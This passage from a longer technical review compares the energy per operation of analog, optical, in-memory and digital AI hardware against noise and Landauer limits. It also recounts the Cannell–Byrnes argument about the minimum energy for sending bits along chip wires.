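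Comparing these figures with those for other machines requires care, because such figures don't all cover the same things. *Optical Neural Networks Should Be Evaluated by Function, Not Only Physics* (2026) lists what published energy and speed figures include. Some cover the whole system, while another gives the power of a single optical element. One efficiency figure is calculated by treating every pixel of the modulator as connected to every pixel of the detector, which raises the number of operations credited to each joule.

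### Multiplying matrices with quadratic energy

The textbook method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes n³ MACs. If the energy per MAC falls as 1/n, the total energy grows only as n². Hamerly and colleagues pointed out that their optical design should scale this way, because it generates and reads only about 3n² numbers while interference does the n³ multiplications.

*Matrix Multiplication in Quadratic Time and Energy?* (Valiant, 2023) works out a version for matrices of zeros and ones under classical physics. The machine could use water, sand or light. Each column of the first matrix has its own branching tree of tubes, which splits its input into n equal parts. Part i flows into output channel i if the column's entry in row i is 1, and into a waste channel if it is 0.

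To multiply the first matrix by a column of the second, one pours a unit of material into each tree whose entry in that column is 1. The amount that collects in channel i, multiplied by n, is the answer for row i. Each column requires n² products but at most n units of material. Building the machine and running it for all n columns both take energy that grows as n², apart from logarithmic factors.

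For this to work, Valiant assumes that the material divides into parts of size 1/n, that the splitters are accurate to better than 1/n², and that nothing loses energy to friction. He also assumes that measuring a quantity to an accuracy ε takes energy proportional only to log(1/ε), so each extra bit adds a fixed amount. With thermal or shot noise, each extra bit instead multiplies the energy by four, which violates this last assumption. Valiant says that his assumptions fail at atomic scales, and that a machine using light must fail once 1/n is comparable to a single photon.

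Noise would change the scaling before that point. Valiant's method is exact, so the machine must tell a total of 500 from 501. If each product delivers p photons, a total of c products gives about cp photons with a fluctuation of √(cp). That fluctuation must be well below p, so p must be larger than c, which can be as large as n. For capacitors the same requirement gives 12 kT × n per product. The energy therefore depends on what the user wants from the output:

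| Required output | Energy per MAC | Energy for two n-by-n matrices |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of bits, products in step | falls as 1/n | grows as n² |
| Fixed SNR, random signs | constant | grows as n³ |
| Exact whole numbers | grows as n | grows as n⁴ |

Quadratic energy is thus plausible for approximate sums whose products reinforce one another, which neural networks sometimes need, but it is not a general property of analog matrix multiplication.

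### The precision a network needs at its outputs

The precision of the inputs and weights is a poor guide to how precisely a machine must compute the sum. *Analysis and Design of a Passive Switched-Capacitor Matrix Multiplier for Approximate Computing* (2016) describes a circuit that adds products as charge on capacitors. With 6-bit inputs and 4-bit weights, an exact sum of 64 products takes 16 bits, but the circuit kept only 6. An image classifier that used the circuit for one layer had the right answer among its top three 85% of the time, against 86% with a digital layer of the same input, weight and output precision.

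Anderson and colleagues trained a Transformer at 8 bits, then lowered its precision to find how much it needed. They settled on 5 bits for inputs, 8 for weights and 7 for outputs. Their models also kept nearly all their accuracy with the errors measured in the team's apparatus, and tolerated more noise in the attention operations than in the other layers. Wang and colleagues trained their digit classifier with 4-bit unit values and 5-bit weights, and their 784-term sums had about 4 bits of precision. Ma and colleagues' hidden units had only two possible outputs and an SNR near 1.

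When the signs are random, the energy depends heavily on the output precision. By the formula for capacitors, a 7-bit output takes about 16,000 kT per MAC, a 4-bit output 255 kT, and an SNR of 1 only 1 kT. With 10,000 products in step, a 7-bit output takes 20 kT. The evidence for the low end of this precision range is weaker for large models, because Ma and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits and small photographs, with a training method designed for the noise. Anderson and colleagues' 7 bits come from a language model, but they had not trained it to tolerate shot noise.

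Some layers of a neural network need more precision than others. In Hamerly and colleagues' simulation of AlexNet, the first layer needed about 20 photons per MAC, while some later layers needed only about one. *Dynamic Precision Analog Computing for Neural Networks* (2021) proposes repeating each analog operation, or encoding each weight in several devices, and averaging the results. The energy per MAC rises in proportion to the number of repetitions, so the machine can save energy by using more repetitions only in the layers that are most sensitive to noise.

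## What analog chips use in practice

A conventional chip moves a neural network's weights from memory to its arithmetic circuits every time it uses them. An in-memory computing chip leaves the weights in place. Each memory cell multiplies an input by its stored weight, and a shared wire adds the products, as in the three-resistor circuit. Most of the in-memory chip's energy goes into converting numbers to analog signals and back.

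### One multiplication from input to output

*MEGATRON* (Nadalini, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) describes a chip that stores its weights in phase-change memory. Each cell contains a material that conducts well when its atoms form crystals and poorly when they are disordered. A strong pulse of current melts part of the material into the disordered form, and a gentler pulse crystallizes it again, so a cell can have many conductances in between. One array multiplies 512 inputs by a 512-by-512 matrix of weights, performing 262,144 MACs in one step.

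The inputs arrive as 8-bit digital numbers. A digital-to-analog converter (DAC) often turns each number into a voltage, but this chip applies a fixed voltage for a time proportional to the number. The energy for this step goes into charging a wire that runs past 512 cells, so it is spread over 512 products. The DAC adds error by rounding each input to the nearest level and clipping any input outside its range.

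Current then flows through the cells and heats them. At a reading voltage of 0.1 volts, a cell with a conductance of 50 microsiemens dissipates half a microwatt, which over 100 nanoseconds comes to 50 femtojoules (1 femtojoule is 1e-15 joules). Designers therefore want cells with low conductance.

The cells also cause most of the error. To program a weight, the chip sends a pulse, reads the cell's conductance and corrects it until it is close enough to the target. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) uses a model of the remaining error fitted to a 64-core phase-change chip. The model gives a typical error of about 1.4% of the largest weight in a column for weights near zero, 5% for middling weights and 12% for the largest. Rounding to about 3.5 bits would also cause a 5% error.

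After a cell is programmed, its disordered material slowly relaxes and its conductance falls, which is called drift. The conductance also fluctuates from moment to moment, which is called read noise. Syed, Coccia and colleagues (2026), in *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads*, reduced both by placing a thin carbon film under the phase-change material. The film carries much of the reading current, so changes in the disordered region affect the reading less. In one version of the cell, the conductance would fall by about 8% as the time since programming grew a millionfold, for example from one second to 12 days. A small array of these cells multiplied matrices with more than 5 effective bits, compared with the usual 3 to 4. The array had only 80 cells, too few to test the errors that long wires cause.

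Since one cell can hold only a few levels, designers often split a weight across two cells, as a high digit and a low digit. Aktukmak and Roberts (2026), in *Closed-Form Optimal Weight Splitting for Matrix–Vector Multiply on Noisy In-Memory Accelerators*, considered cells that hold whole numbers from −7 to 7. Multiplying the high digit by 16 gives the pair a wide range, but it also multiplies the high cell's noise by 16. Storing the same value in both cells averages out some noise but adds little resolution. In their simulation of 512-by-512 arrays running two small language models, the best multiplier was 5, which gave about half a bit more precision than 16 and a quarter of a bit more than identical copies. Using a second cell roughly doubles the array's work in all these schemes.

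The column wire adds the currents without any extra circuit, but its resistance lowers the voltage that reaches cells far from the voltage source, by an amount that depends on the currents flowing at the time. At the end of the wire, the current sets the speed of an oscillator, and a counter records how many cycles it completes. The oscillator and counter form the chip's analog-to-digital converter (ADC), and the count is the digital result.

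### Why the converter uses so much

Representing every possible sum of 512 products of 8-bit inputs and 4-bit weights would take about 21 bits. Designers use converters with fewer bits, such as Nadalini and colleagues', which produces at most 11.

A converter holds its input on a capacitor while measuring it, so the energy it needs to overcome thermal noise quadruples with each extra bit. In Murmann's 2021 formula, this energy overtakes that used by the rest of the circuitry at about 10 bits. The formula gives about 900 femtojoules for an 8-bit conversion, 2,000 for 10 bits and 18,000 for 12 bits. If 512 products share one conversion, it adds 1.7 femtojoules to each MAC at 8 bits. At 12 bits it adds 35 femtojoules, as much as Nadalini and colleagues' entire chip uses per MAC.

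*Design Space Exploration for ReRAM-based Architectures to Address Scaling Non-idealities* (2026) points out that doubling an array's width and height spreads the energy of each conversion over twice as many MACs. But the longer wires add error, and the best array size is an open question. Kavishwar and Shanbhag found that ADCs still take up to 60% of the energy in the best recent chips.

The other approach is to reduce the number of bits needed. When the inputs and weights are ones and zeros, the sum is always a whole number, so the wire has a limited set of correct voltages. Kavishwar and Shanbhag save bits by aligning the converter's steps with those voltages, so that small amounts of noise round away. In an example with 16 inputs and a 3-bit converter, this cut the error power to about a seventh of what the best standard setting gave. *SMART-AIMC* (2026) sets the converter resolution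 for each part of a network according to its sensitivity to error.

Some weights can stay digital. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing* covers mixture-of-experts language models, which send each word to only a few of their many sub-networks. These models are too large to retrain for noisy hardware, so the method uses digital hardware for the parts that process every word and for the sub-networks with the largest weights. The parts that process every word hold only 5 to 6% of the weights, so most of the model can still run on analog arrays.

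A machine can also avoid conversions by keeping its intermediate results analog. *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* describes a Microsoft machine that multiplies with light and does the remaining steps with analog electronics. It feeds the result straight back to the input and repeats this loop every 20 nanoseconds until the values settle. Only the final answer needs converting.

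### What measured chips use

Chip designers usually report efficiency in TOPS/W (trillions of operations per second per watt). The table below converts these figures to energy per MAC, counting a MAC as two operations. Some papers may count it as one, in which case their energy per MAC would be half the value shown.

Nadalini and colleagues measured the phase-change figures themselves and compiled those for the memristor, magnetic-memory and digital in-memory chips. (A memristor is a resistor with a resistance that voltage pulses can change.) *IMC-CLINIC* (2026) gives the figure for a chip that computes in SRAM, the fast memory on ordinary processors. Undavalli, Rashed and colleagues describe the radio chip in *Maximum-Entropy Analog Computing Approaching ExaOPS-per-Watt Energy-efficiency at the RF-Edge* (2025). *Metadevices that compute* (2026) covers the optical chip PACE, and *Integrated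 photonic neuromorphic computing* (2025) covers a processor from the company Lightmatter. For Nvidia's B200, a data-centre accelerator, *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* (2026) gives the speeds and *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the power, 1,000 watts.

The last column divides each figure by the noise-limited energy of one analog value at the stated precision.

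| Machine | Precision | Energy per MAC (femtojoules) | What the figure covers | Multiple of noise-limited energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase-change, 2026, inputs in batches | 4 effective bits per weight | 35 | Analog unit with converters | 2,600 |
| Same chip, one input list at a time | 4 effective bits per weight | 106 | Analog unit with converters | 8,000 |
| Memristor, 2026 | 8 bits nominal | 18 | Analog unit, 55% of inputs zero | 5 |
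| Magnetic memory, 2025 | 1-bit inputs and weights, 3-bit output | 2.7 | Analog unit | 800 |
| SRAM, 2024 | Scaled to 1 bit | 0.25 | Analog unit | 1,200 |
| Radio correlator, 2025 | About 8 bits at the output | 1 to 36 | What the paper calls the system | 0.3 to 11 |
| PACE, optical, 2025 | 7.6 effective bits | 840 | Chip and lasers | 430 |
| Lightmatter, optical, 2025 | 8 bits assumed | 2,400 | Electrical power | 700 |
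| Digital in-memory SRAM, 2023 | 4 bits, exact | 26 | In-memory unit | 2,000 |
| Nvidia B200, digital | 4-bit floating point | 220 | Whole accelerator at peak speed | 17,000 |
| Nvidia B200, digital | 8-bit floating point | 440 | Whole accelerator at peak speed | 130 |

These multiples understate how far chips that add many products are from the physical limit, because the products share the energy of one output. If 512 products add in step, the minimum energy per MAC is 512 times lower than the minimum used to calculate the last column.

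The memristor chip's multiple of 5 is also misleading because chips usually build an 8-bit weight from several lower-precision cells and combine the results digitally, so no single signal has to carry 8 bits. *IMC-CLINIC* counts an 8-bit MAC as 64 one-bit products, which take about 16 femtojoules on the SRAM chip. That is 5 times the noise-limited energy at 8 bits, but each one-bit product takes 1,200 times the noise-limited energy at 1 bit.

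*A Reconfigurable Computing In-Memory Macro with Charge-sharing-based Weighted Accumulator* (2026) gives more evidence that thermal noise does not yet determine how much energy analog chips use. In simulation, its design uses about 2 femtojoules per MAC with 1-bit inputs, 2-bit weights and 1-bit outputs, and about 240 with 7-bit inputs, 4-bit weights and 7-bit outputs. This increase of about 120 times is roughly proportional to the product of the three bit counts. If thermal noise at the output determined the energy, the six extra output bits alone would multiply it by 4,096.

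The radio correlator comes closest to the limit, but its figures are hard to interpret. It measures how well two radio signals match by applying them to a group of transistors and reading a single output voltage, so 256 products share one output. Undavalli and colleagues report 1,793 TOPS/W at 8 bits. Their abstract describes these operations as bit operations, and an 8-bit multiplication contains 64 of them, which is why the table gives a wide range. The precision also depends on the signals, with an error of about 0.4% for repeating signals, which is close to 8 bits, and about 3% for random ones.

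They also report more than 800,000 TOPS/W at just over 3 bits, by reading the output after 10 trillionths of a second instead of waiting for it to settle. That is 2.5 to 11 attojoules per MAC, depending on how operations are counted. The chip stores each input sample on capacitors of 20 femtofarads, and 11 attojoules would charge one of them to only about 24 millivolts, so the figure probably leaves out most of the energy for loading the inputs.

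### Analog against digital

In the table, the phase-change chip uses about a sixth of the B200's energy for a 4-bit MAC, but the B200's figure includes its memory and links to other chips. Digital in-memory computing is a fairer comparison. Nadalini and colleagues calculate that their chip is 5.9 times as efficient as the digital SRAM chip in the table, after multiplying each chip's TOPS/W by the number of bits in its inputs and weights. But they use the digital chip's result with 1-bit numbers. Using its 4-bit result, scaled the same way, reduces the advantage to 1.5 times. The digital chip also gives exact answers, though the phase-change chip stores about 12 times as many weights per unit area and keeps them when the power is off.

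The optical chips are less energy-efficient. PACE uses nearly twice as much energy per MAC as the B200 at 8 bits. Its main advantage is speed, since it multiplies a 64-by-64 matrix in 3 nanoseconds. For Lightmatter's processor, *Integrated photonic neuromorphic computing* gives 65.5 trillion operations per second at 78 watts in its text but 65.5 TOPS/W in its table, which overstates the efficiency by a factor of 78.

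In chips that compute with light, the supporting electronics use most of the power. *Monolithic Silicon‐Photonics Sign‐Sign Dot‐Product Circuits Toward Artificial Intelligence and Multiple‐Input Multiple‐Output Accelerators* projects from measurements of a small array that the power per multiplier falls from 5 milliwatts in a 4-by-4 array to 0.18 milliwatts in a 256-by-256 array, because each electronic circuit serves more optical parts. *Metadevices that compute* concludes that the energy case for computing with light is promising but not yet proven, because converters, lasers and detectors can use most of the energy.

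### From the array to the whole chip

A fast, efficient array improves only the part of the computation it performs. The magnetic-memory chip uses 2.7 femtojoules per MAC in its analog unit, but about 120 femtojoules per MAC, or 46 times as much, when it runs a whole network that tracks objects in video. Part of the difference comes from the attention layers, which the chip computes with more precise 8-bit numbers.

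Time spent waiting for inputs also raises the energy used per operation. Nadalini and colleagues' analog unit draws about 46 milliwatts whether inputs arrive in batches or one list at a time, but it does only a third as much work in the second case. A language model can process a prompt in batches, but it writes its answer one token at a time because each token depends on the one before.

Nadalini and colleagues simulated a larger version of their chip running one layer of SmolLM-135M, a small language model. When processing a prompt, the simulated chip ran the parts of the layer that use stored weights about 60 times as fast as its digital cores did, but the whole layer only about 2.5 times as fast. The overall speedup was smaller because attention multiplies pairs of values that change with every prompt, so the memory array cannot hold either of them in advance.

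The energy saving was much larger, about 10.5 times, when the model generated its answer. A digital chip without room for the weights must fetch them from external memory for every token, which takes an estimated 5 picojoules per bit. Fetching a 4-bit weight therefore takes 20 picojoules, about 190 times the energy of the analog multiplication that uses it. Most of the saving comes from keeping the weights on the chip, so a digital chip with enough on-chip memory would get much of it too. The model's accuracy barely changed when the measured noise of the phase-change cells was added in software.

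### Machines that use thermal noise

The chips above spend energy to keep signals above the noise. Thermodynamic computers instead use noise to move their parts, with the forces on those parts set so that the random motion leads to a useful result. Whitelam (2025), in *Training thermodynamic computers by gradient descent*, simulated one that recognizes handwritten digits.

Whitelam's machine has 74 fluctuating units, which could be voltages in a circuit. A spring-like force keeps each unit near zero. The 64 hidden units influence one another and the ten output units, and the pixels of the image push on all 74 units. The machine runs for a fixed time, too short for it to reach equilibrium, and the output unit with the highest value gives the answer. To train it, Whitelam first trained an ordinary neural network and defined an ideal path for each unit towards the matching value in that network.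 He then adjusted the forces to make the noisy machine as likely as possible to follow these paths.

The simulated machine classified 92.0% of test images correctly when Whitelam averaged ten runs, and 91.7% in a single run. The ordinary network reached 97.3%. Each classification by the simulated machine released about 1e4 kT of heat. Including the energy needed to supply the pixels and the forces, Whitelam estimated a total of about 1e5 kT, or 4e-16 joules. The ordinary network needs 26,432 MACs, or about 5e12 kT at 1 picojoule each.

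The ratio of more than 1e7 compares an ideal analog device with a digital one of ordinary efficiency, and it leaves out the energy needed to read the answer. By Murmann's formula, converting ten outputs at 4 bits each would use about 1e9 kT, or 10,000 times the estimate for the whole computation. Including that energy would reduce the ratio to about 5,000, and the analog device would still be less accurate. The hardware is also at an early stage. Tkachenko cites an analog processor with eight cells that draws random samples and inverts matrices.

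Tkachenko also cites a design for an all-transistor sampler, which generates images by repeatedly resetting many simple cells at random, with odds that depend on the other cells. Each cell update takes about 2 femtojoules, or nearly 500,000 kT. He calculates that a spring network running at full speed needs at least about 10 kT per moving part for its result to stand out from the noise, so the sampler is about 5e4 times above that minimum. Digital accelerators are about 1e7 times above the Landauer minimum he uses for them, and he concludes that machines like the sampler have already closed most of the gap on a logarithmic scale.

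That comparison measures each machine against a different minimum. Updating a sampling cell also takes much less computation than a 16-bit multiplication, and one image takes many updates. The energy for a whole task is a better guide, and the sampler's designers project that it would use about 1e4 times less energy than a graphics chip on an image benchmark.

### How much further the hardware may go

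In 2020 Carlsmith estimated that digital hardware used 1e5 to 1e6 times as much energy as Landauer's bound, and reported expectations that it would level off at 1e3 to 1e5 times. Such figures depend heavily on how many bit erasures are assumed per operation. The B200 uses about 0.9 picojoules for a 16-bit MAC, which is about 1.5e5 times the bound at 8b² erasures per multiplication (2,048 for 16 bits), but about 1e7 times the bound at Tkachenko's 16 erasures per FLOP.

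Nvidia's B200 uses about 40% less energy per 16-bit operation than the H100, and using 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones cuts the energy by another factor of four. *Scaling Inference Prefill* gives peak speeds of 4.5e15 8-bit FLOP/s for the B200, 1.75e16 for Nvidia's Rubin and a projected 3.5e16 for a possible successor. Larger chips also draw more power, so efficiency improves less than speed. If a Rubin chip used 2,000 watts, its energy per 8-bit MAC would be about half the B200's.

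Transistors have limited room to improve, since by Ray and Crutchfield's figures today's gates use only 10 to 100 times their practical minimum energy. If the rest of the accelerator improved as much as its gates, its energy per operation could fall by the same factor, to about 1.5e3 to 1.5e4 times the bound, which is inside the range Carlsmith reported. A 4-bit MAC would then take 2 to 22 femtojoules, at least 170 times the noise-limited energy of a 4-bit analog value.

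Forecasts for analog machines are bolder and rest on less evidence. In *Roadmap on Neuromorphic Photonics* (2025), the Microsoft team estimates that its optical computer, once large enough, could be more than 100 times as efficient as the best digital hardware at 8 bits. With the B200 as the baseline, that is about 4 femtojoules per MAC, close to the noise-limited energy of one 8-bit value. This is physically possible because many products would share each output, but the other optical processors in the table use hundreds of times as much energy.

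Investment has so far favoured using light to carry data between chips rather than to compute. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, Lightmatter had raised $850 million by October 2025, and although it develops an optical processor, its recent products mostly carry data.

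## What it costs to move signals along wires

In-memory computing removes the largest flow of data on an ordinary AI chip, because the weights stay where they are. The activations, the values that the units of one layer pass to the next, still have to travel along metal wires. The chip charges and discharges these wires just as it does the nodes of its logic gates, so each change of bit turns ½CV² into heat. A wire's capacitance C is proportional to its length, so the energy grows with length and with the square of the voltage V.

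A reader's comment under *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (Byrnes, 2023) cites measurements of an Intel process whose best wires have 0.15 femtofarads of capacitance per micrometre. At 0.7 volts, flipping a bit on a millimetre of this wire dissipates about 37 femtojoules. With random data, the bit flips half the time, so the average is about 18 femtojoules per bit. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) adds that long wires need repeaters to restore the signal, which can make the energy grow faster than the length. According to *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?* (2026), the wires in a modern phone processor routinely use more energy than the gates.

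Analog arrays greatly reduce this traffic. Nadalini and colleagues' phase-change array takes in 512 numbers and puts out 512. At 8 bits each, that is 8,192 bits for 262,144 MACs, or about 0.6 femtojoules per MAC for each millimetre the numbers travel. Fetching a 4-bit weight from a millimetre away for every MAC would take about 74 femtojoules per MAC. Charging the wires inside an array also takes energy, which *Energy and Scaling Limits of Phase-Change Memory* (2026) includes in its calculations for an array of 1,000 by 1,000 cells at 1 volt. If the lines are 40 nanometres apart, charging one takes about 6 femtojoules, spread over 1,000 cells.

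Distance matters more in a machine the size of a brain. *Brain Efficiency* calculates that reading 1e15 bits of weights from memory 3 centimetres away would take nearly 3,000 joules, or 300 kilowatts at 100 reads per second. Sending only the neurons' outputs that far would take about 10,000 times less power, but the resulting 30 watts is still more than the whole brain uses. Both figures assume that moving a bit one millimetre takes 100 femtojoules, and there was later a long argument about whether that number can be lowered.

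### Cannell's row of tiles

Cannell derived the number from a model of a wire as a row of tiles, without using capacitance. Each tile holds one bit and passes it to the next tile, overwriting the bit there, so in this model every step erases a bit and must dissipate energy. He set the energy per tile at 0.1 to 1 electronvolt, his range for a bit that thermal noise will not flip too often. He set the tile length to the de Broglie wavelength of an electron, which is roughly the distance over which quantum mechanics blurs its position, and is about 1 nanometre at 1 electronvolt.

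One electronvolt per nanometre is 160 femtojoules per millimetre, which Cannell rounded to 100. With 0.1 electronvolts and elaborate error correction, he got about 10. By his own figures, an electron at 0.1 electronvolts has a wavelength of about 3 nanometres, which would lower this estimate to 5. He called the result fundamental for wires that dissipate their signals and considered it an excellent fit to real chips. He exempted light and superconductors from the start, but thought both impractical for the short connections inside a chip. Light is too bulky because its wavelength is about a thousand times the electron's.

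If the tile model were right, better transistors would do little to reduce the energy needed to send signals along wires, and a brain that uses about as much energy on its wiring as the model predicts would be close to a physical limit.

### A minimum of zero

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training, replied that thermodynamics sets no minimum energy for moving a bit. He pointed out that all the digital information on Earth travels around the Sun every year using roughly zero energy. Landauer had reached the same conclusion, as Freitas, Harunari and Esposito (2026) recount in *Thermodynamic efficiency of communication channels*. Landauer described ways of sending a bit that dissipate less energy the more slowly they run.

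One of Landauer's schemes resembles Cannell's tiles. Each cell in a row holds a particle in one of two wells, like the bead in the erasure experiments. A cell copies its bit into an empty neighbour, and the copy then guides the first cell back to its empty state. No information is lost, because the bit still exists in the neighbour, so the transfer can release arbitrarily little heat if it is slow enough. Even if a wire did consist of tiles, Landauer's principle would not require 1 electronvolt per tile.

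Freitas and colleagues analyse channels in which the sender switches the input suddenly and then holds it until the output settles, as in ordinary logic gates. Such a channel must dissipate more than kT per nat of information it carries (a nat is 1/ln 2, or about 1.44, bits). For a channel that sends 0s and 1s equally often and gets one bit in 1e17 wrong, their formula gives at least 20 kT per bit. In a footnote, Byrnes allowed for up to about 20 kT per bit and rounded it to zero. Seed Daily reports that Yadav and Wolpert go further and argue that communication always releases some heat. But 20 kT does not grow with distance, and it is tiny compared with the 2.7 million kT per millimetre that Byrnes estimates a chip wire dissipates.

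### Why chips use so much more

Byrnes attributes the difference to a mismatch between the voltages that wires and transistors need, an explanation he credits to Eli Yablonovitch of the University of California, Berkeley. A transistor blocks current with an energy barrier, which a voltage raises or lowers. Heat carries some electrons over the barrier anyway, and at room temperature it takes at least 60 millivolts to cut that leak by a factor of ten. Reliable switching therefore takes about 500 millivolts. A wire's signal only has to stand out from electrical noise. Byrnes estimates that 0.7 millivolts is comfortably enough, which is 20 times the noise on a typical wire at frequencies up to 3 gigahertz.

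Chips use the same voltage to switch transistors and to send signals along wires. Since the energy depends on the square of the voltage, Byrnes concludes that wire losses are about six orders of magnitude higher than they need to be. His conclusion is optimistic for short wires. By his estimate, a 1-millimetre wire has a capacitance of about 90 femtofarads, which gives a total thermal noise across all frequencies of 0.2 millivolts by the kT/C formula. A signal 20 times as large needs 4.3 millivolts, so the saving falls from about 500,000-fold to about 13,000-fold unless the receiver filters out the faster noise. Either saving is far larger than the tile model allows.

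Running wires at about a millivolt would require a component that nobody can yet manufacture at scale. One approach puts a tiny converter in front of each transistor to raise the wire's voltage about 500 times. An IBM group proposed making these converters from pairs of piezoelectric blocks, in which a voltage makes one block squeeze the other, which then produces a larger voltage, but the group seems to have dropped the project. The other approach is a switch that responds to about a millivolt. For example, the force on a microscopic mechanical arm carrying 1,000 electron charges would be 1,000 times the force on one electron at the same voltage. Byrnes also lists switches based on quantum tunnelling and on magnetism, and says the difference between on and off is still too small in the magnetic ones. He does not predict that any of these will reach commercial chips.

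### The match with real chips

Cannell's best evidence was that his number fits. Byrnes called that a coincidence, and his own estimate shows how it arises. Taking a capacitance of ten times the electric constant ε₀ per unit length, a supply of 0.5 volts and a wire that changes on half the bits, he gets about 11 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. (Counting only the heat from each change would halve this.)

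An Intel wire with a capacitance of 0.15 femtofarads per micrometre, charged to 1 volt, holds about 0.94 extra electrons per nanometre. Each electron took 1 electronvolt from the supply, so charging the wire takes about 0.94 electronvolts per nanometre. This is close to the tile model's figure only by coincidence, because it depends on ε₀, the shape of the wire and the choice of 1 volt. At half a volt, the wire holds half as many electrons, each with half the energy, so the total energy falls to a quarter. The tile model still has one electron per nanometre, so its energy falls only by half.

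In link designs, the energy per bit scales roughly with the square of the voltage. *CLIPGen* (2026) models links between chiplets (small chips that share a package). Over 30 millimetres, it gives 0.77 picojoules per bit in a process that runs at 0.8 volts and 1.2 to 1.4 in two processes that run at 1 volt, so the energy is 36 to 45% lower at 0.8 volts. The drop should be 36% if energy depends on the square of the voltage and 20% if it is proportional to the voltage. This is only supporting evidence, since the processes differ in other ways and the model itself assumes the capacitor formula, though its designers calibrated it against a measured prototype.

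Byrnes also objected to the picture of separate bits along the wire. When the voltage at one end of a 100-micrometre wire rises over a tenth of a nanosecond, the signal crosses the wire in about a hundredth of that time, so the voltage rises along the whole wire together, with no neighbouring tiles in different states and no bits to overwrite. Charging the wire's capacitance still dissipates energy, but the amount depends on how the chip charges it.

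The tile model came from papers by the engineers Cavin and Zhirnov. According to a commenter under Byrnes's essay, they used it for a hypothetical processor packed as densely as possible, where each switch has to copy its output to about four others. The energy per tile represented the number of electrons needed for each receiving switch to be likely to get one. For long wires, Cavin and Zhirnov used the ordinary capacitor formula. This is the most damaging point against the original claim, because it removes the tile model's main support in the literature.

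### The coaxial cable

Ege Erdil, another participant, suggested looking for a real cable that would violate Cannell's bound, though he doubted it would work. A contributor called spxtr then did the calculation, which *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) reproduces. It considers 1 watt of signal at frequencies up to 5 gigahertz, sent through 100 metres of rigid coaxial cable, a wire inside a metal tube. Less than a tenth of the power reaches the far end, and the rest heats the cable.

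The most information that a channel can carry is given by the Shannon–Hartley theorem,

bits per second = B log₂(1 + S/N),

where B is the range of frequencies, S the received signal power and N the noise power. With thermal noise at 100 °C, the cable can carry about 160 billion bits per second. Dividing the lost power by that rate and by the length gives 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, 200 times below the low end of Cannell's range. A hundred times as much noise would raise it only to 0.07. Less signal power would lower it further, at the price of a slower link.

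Cannell objected that real coaxial links use 1 to 5 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. Spxtr answered that those figures include the powered electronics at each end. The electronics could easily account for the difference. Reaching 160 billion bits per second takes about 16 bits of precision in each of 10 billion samples per second. Murmann's formula for converters gives about 43 watts for that, which would add 2.7 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. The calculation shows that electrons moving in ordinary copper need not lose 10 femtojoules per millimetre, but because of the electronics, nobody would build the device it describes.

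### What Cannell kept

In a later comment under Byrnes's essay, Cannell said he regretted using the word "fundamental". He now claimed a trade-off between energy and space. A link that dissipates its signal loses at least one bit energy for each physical bit along its length, and in the densest possible devices, where single electrons hold the bits, each physical bit is about a nanometre long. Larger signals, such as the waves in a coaxial cable, lose less energy per millimetre but need much thicker wires. He also suggested that carbon nanotubes, in which electrons travel much farther between collisions than in copper, might reduce the loss to about 0.1 femtojoules per bit per millimetre.

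His remaining evidence was that evolution and engineering had arrived at similar energy use, which he took as a sign of a hard limit. He estimated that among axons, the fibres that carry spikes, the thinnest use about 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre and those with an insulating sheath use about 5, close to the figure for copper wires.

The capacitor formula gives the same result for axons without any such limit. A cell membrane has a capacitance of about 1 microfarad per square centimetre, so a bare axon 0.2 micrometres thick has about 6 picofarads per millimetre. Changing its voltage by 0.1 volts takes about 60 femtojoules per millimetre. The axon has about 40 times the capacitance of the Intel wire and about a seventh of its voltage, and these differences nearly cancel because the energy depends on the square of the voltage. Cannell's figures for axons also differ from each other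 by a factor of 20, so there is no single biological value.

He is right that thick cables take up too much space to replace the wires of a chip, and Byrnes agreed that light and superconductors are unlikely to cut total wire losses by orders of magnitude. The restated claim is about what designers can build in a small volume, and it no longer excludes low-voltage signalling on thin wires.

### The prize

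A contest partly prompted the argument. In *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023), Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel offered money for close scrutiny of Cannell's technical claims, saying he found the analysis impressive but could not assess it himself. He would judge entries on whether they moved the debate forward, not on who was right. The contest drew more than a hundred comments. In July 2023 he named four winners, Erdil, DaemonicSigil, spxtr and Byrnes, who received $150 each. Cannell paid part of the prize money.

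Gietelink Oldenziel was initially sympathetic to Cannell's ideas and gave a talk on them. He later became much more sceptical and thought the tile model "seems likely invalid", at least until Cannell explained it in more detail and submitted it to peer review. He still found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible. He called his own assessment a layman's, so it adds little to the arguments themselves.

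### What links achieve now

Copper wires still fall within the range that Cannell described. The chiplet link in *CLIPGen* uses about 26 femtojoules per bit per millimetre at 48 billion bits per second. *Solid-state transcapacitor, a new gain element for logic, memory and interconnects* (2026) gives the same explanation as Byrnes. The energy per length depends on ε₀, the wire's geometry and the square of the voltage, and the threshold voltage of the transistors at each end limits how far designers can lower that voltage. The paper proposes a new device and aims for a hundredfold energy reduction over the next 20 to 30 years.

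Optical links use most of their energy at the two ends, so they save energy only over longer distances. *3D Electronic-Photonic Heterogenous Interconnect Platforms Enabling Energy-Efficient Scalable Architectures* (2025) models an optical link that uses 50 femtojoules per bit for the circuit that drives the modulator and 60 for the receiver, and this link uses less energy than copper beyond about 15 millimetres. The paper also lists 1,900 femtojoules per bit for a circuit that recovers the timing of the signal, so in practice the supporting electronics can use far more energy than the link. *Link Quality Aware Pathfinding for Chiplet Interconnects* (2026) also finds that long-reach optical links use more energy than short electrical ones at the distances between chiplets.

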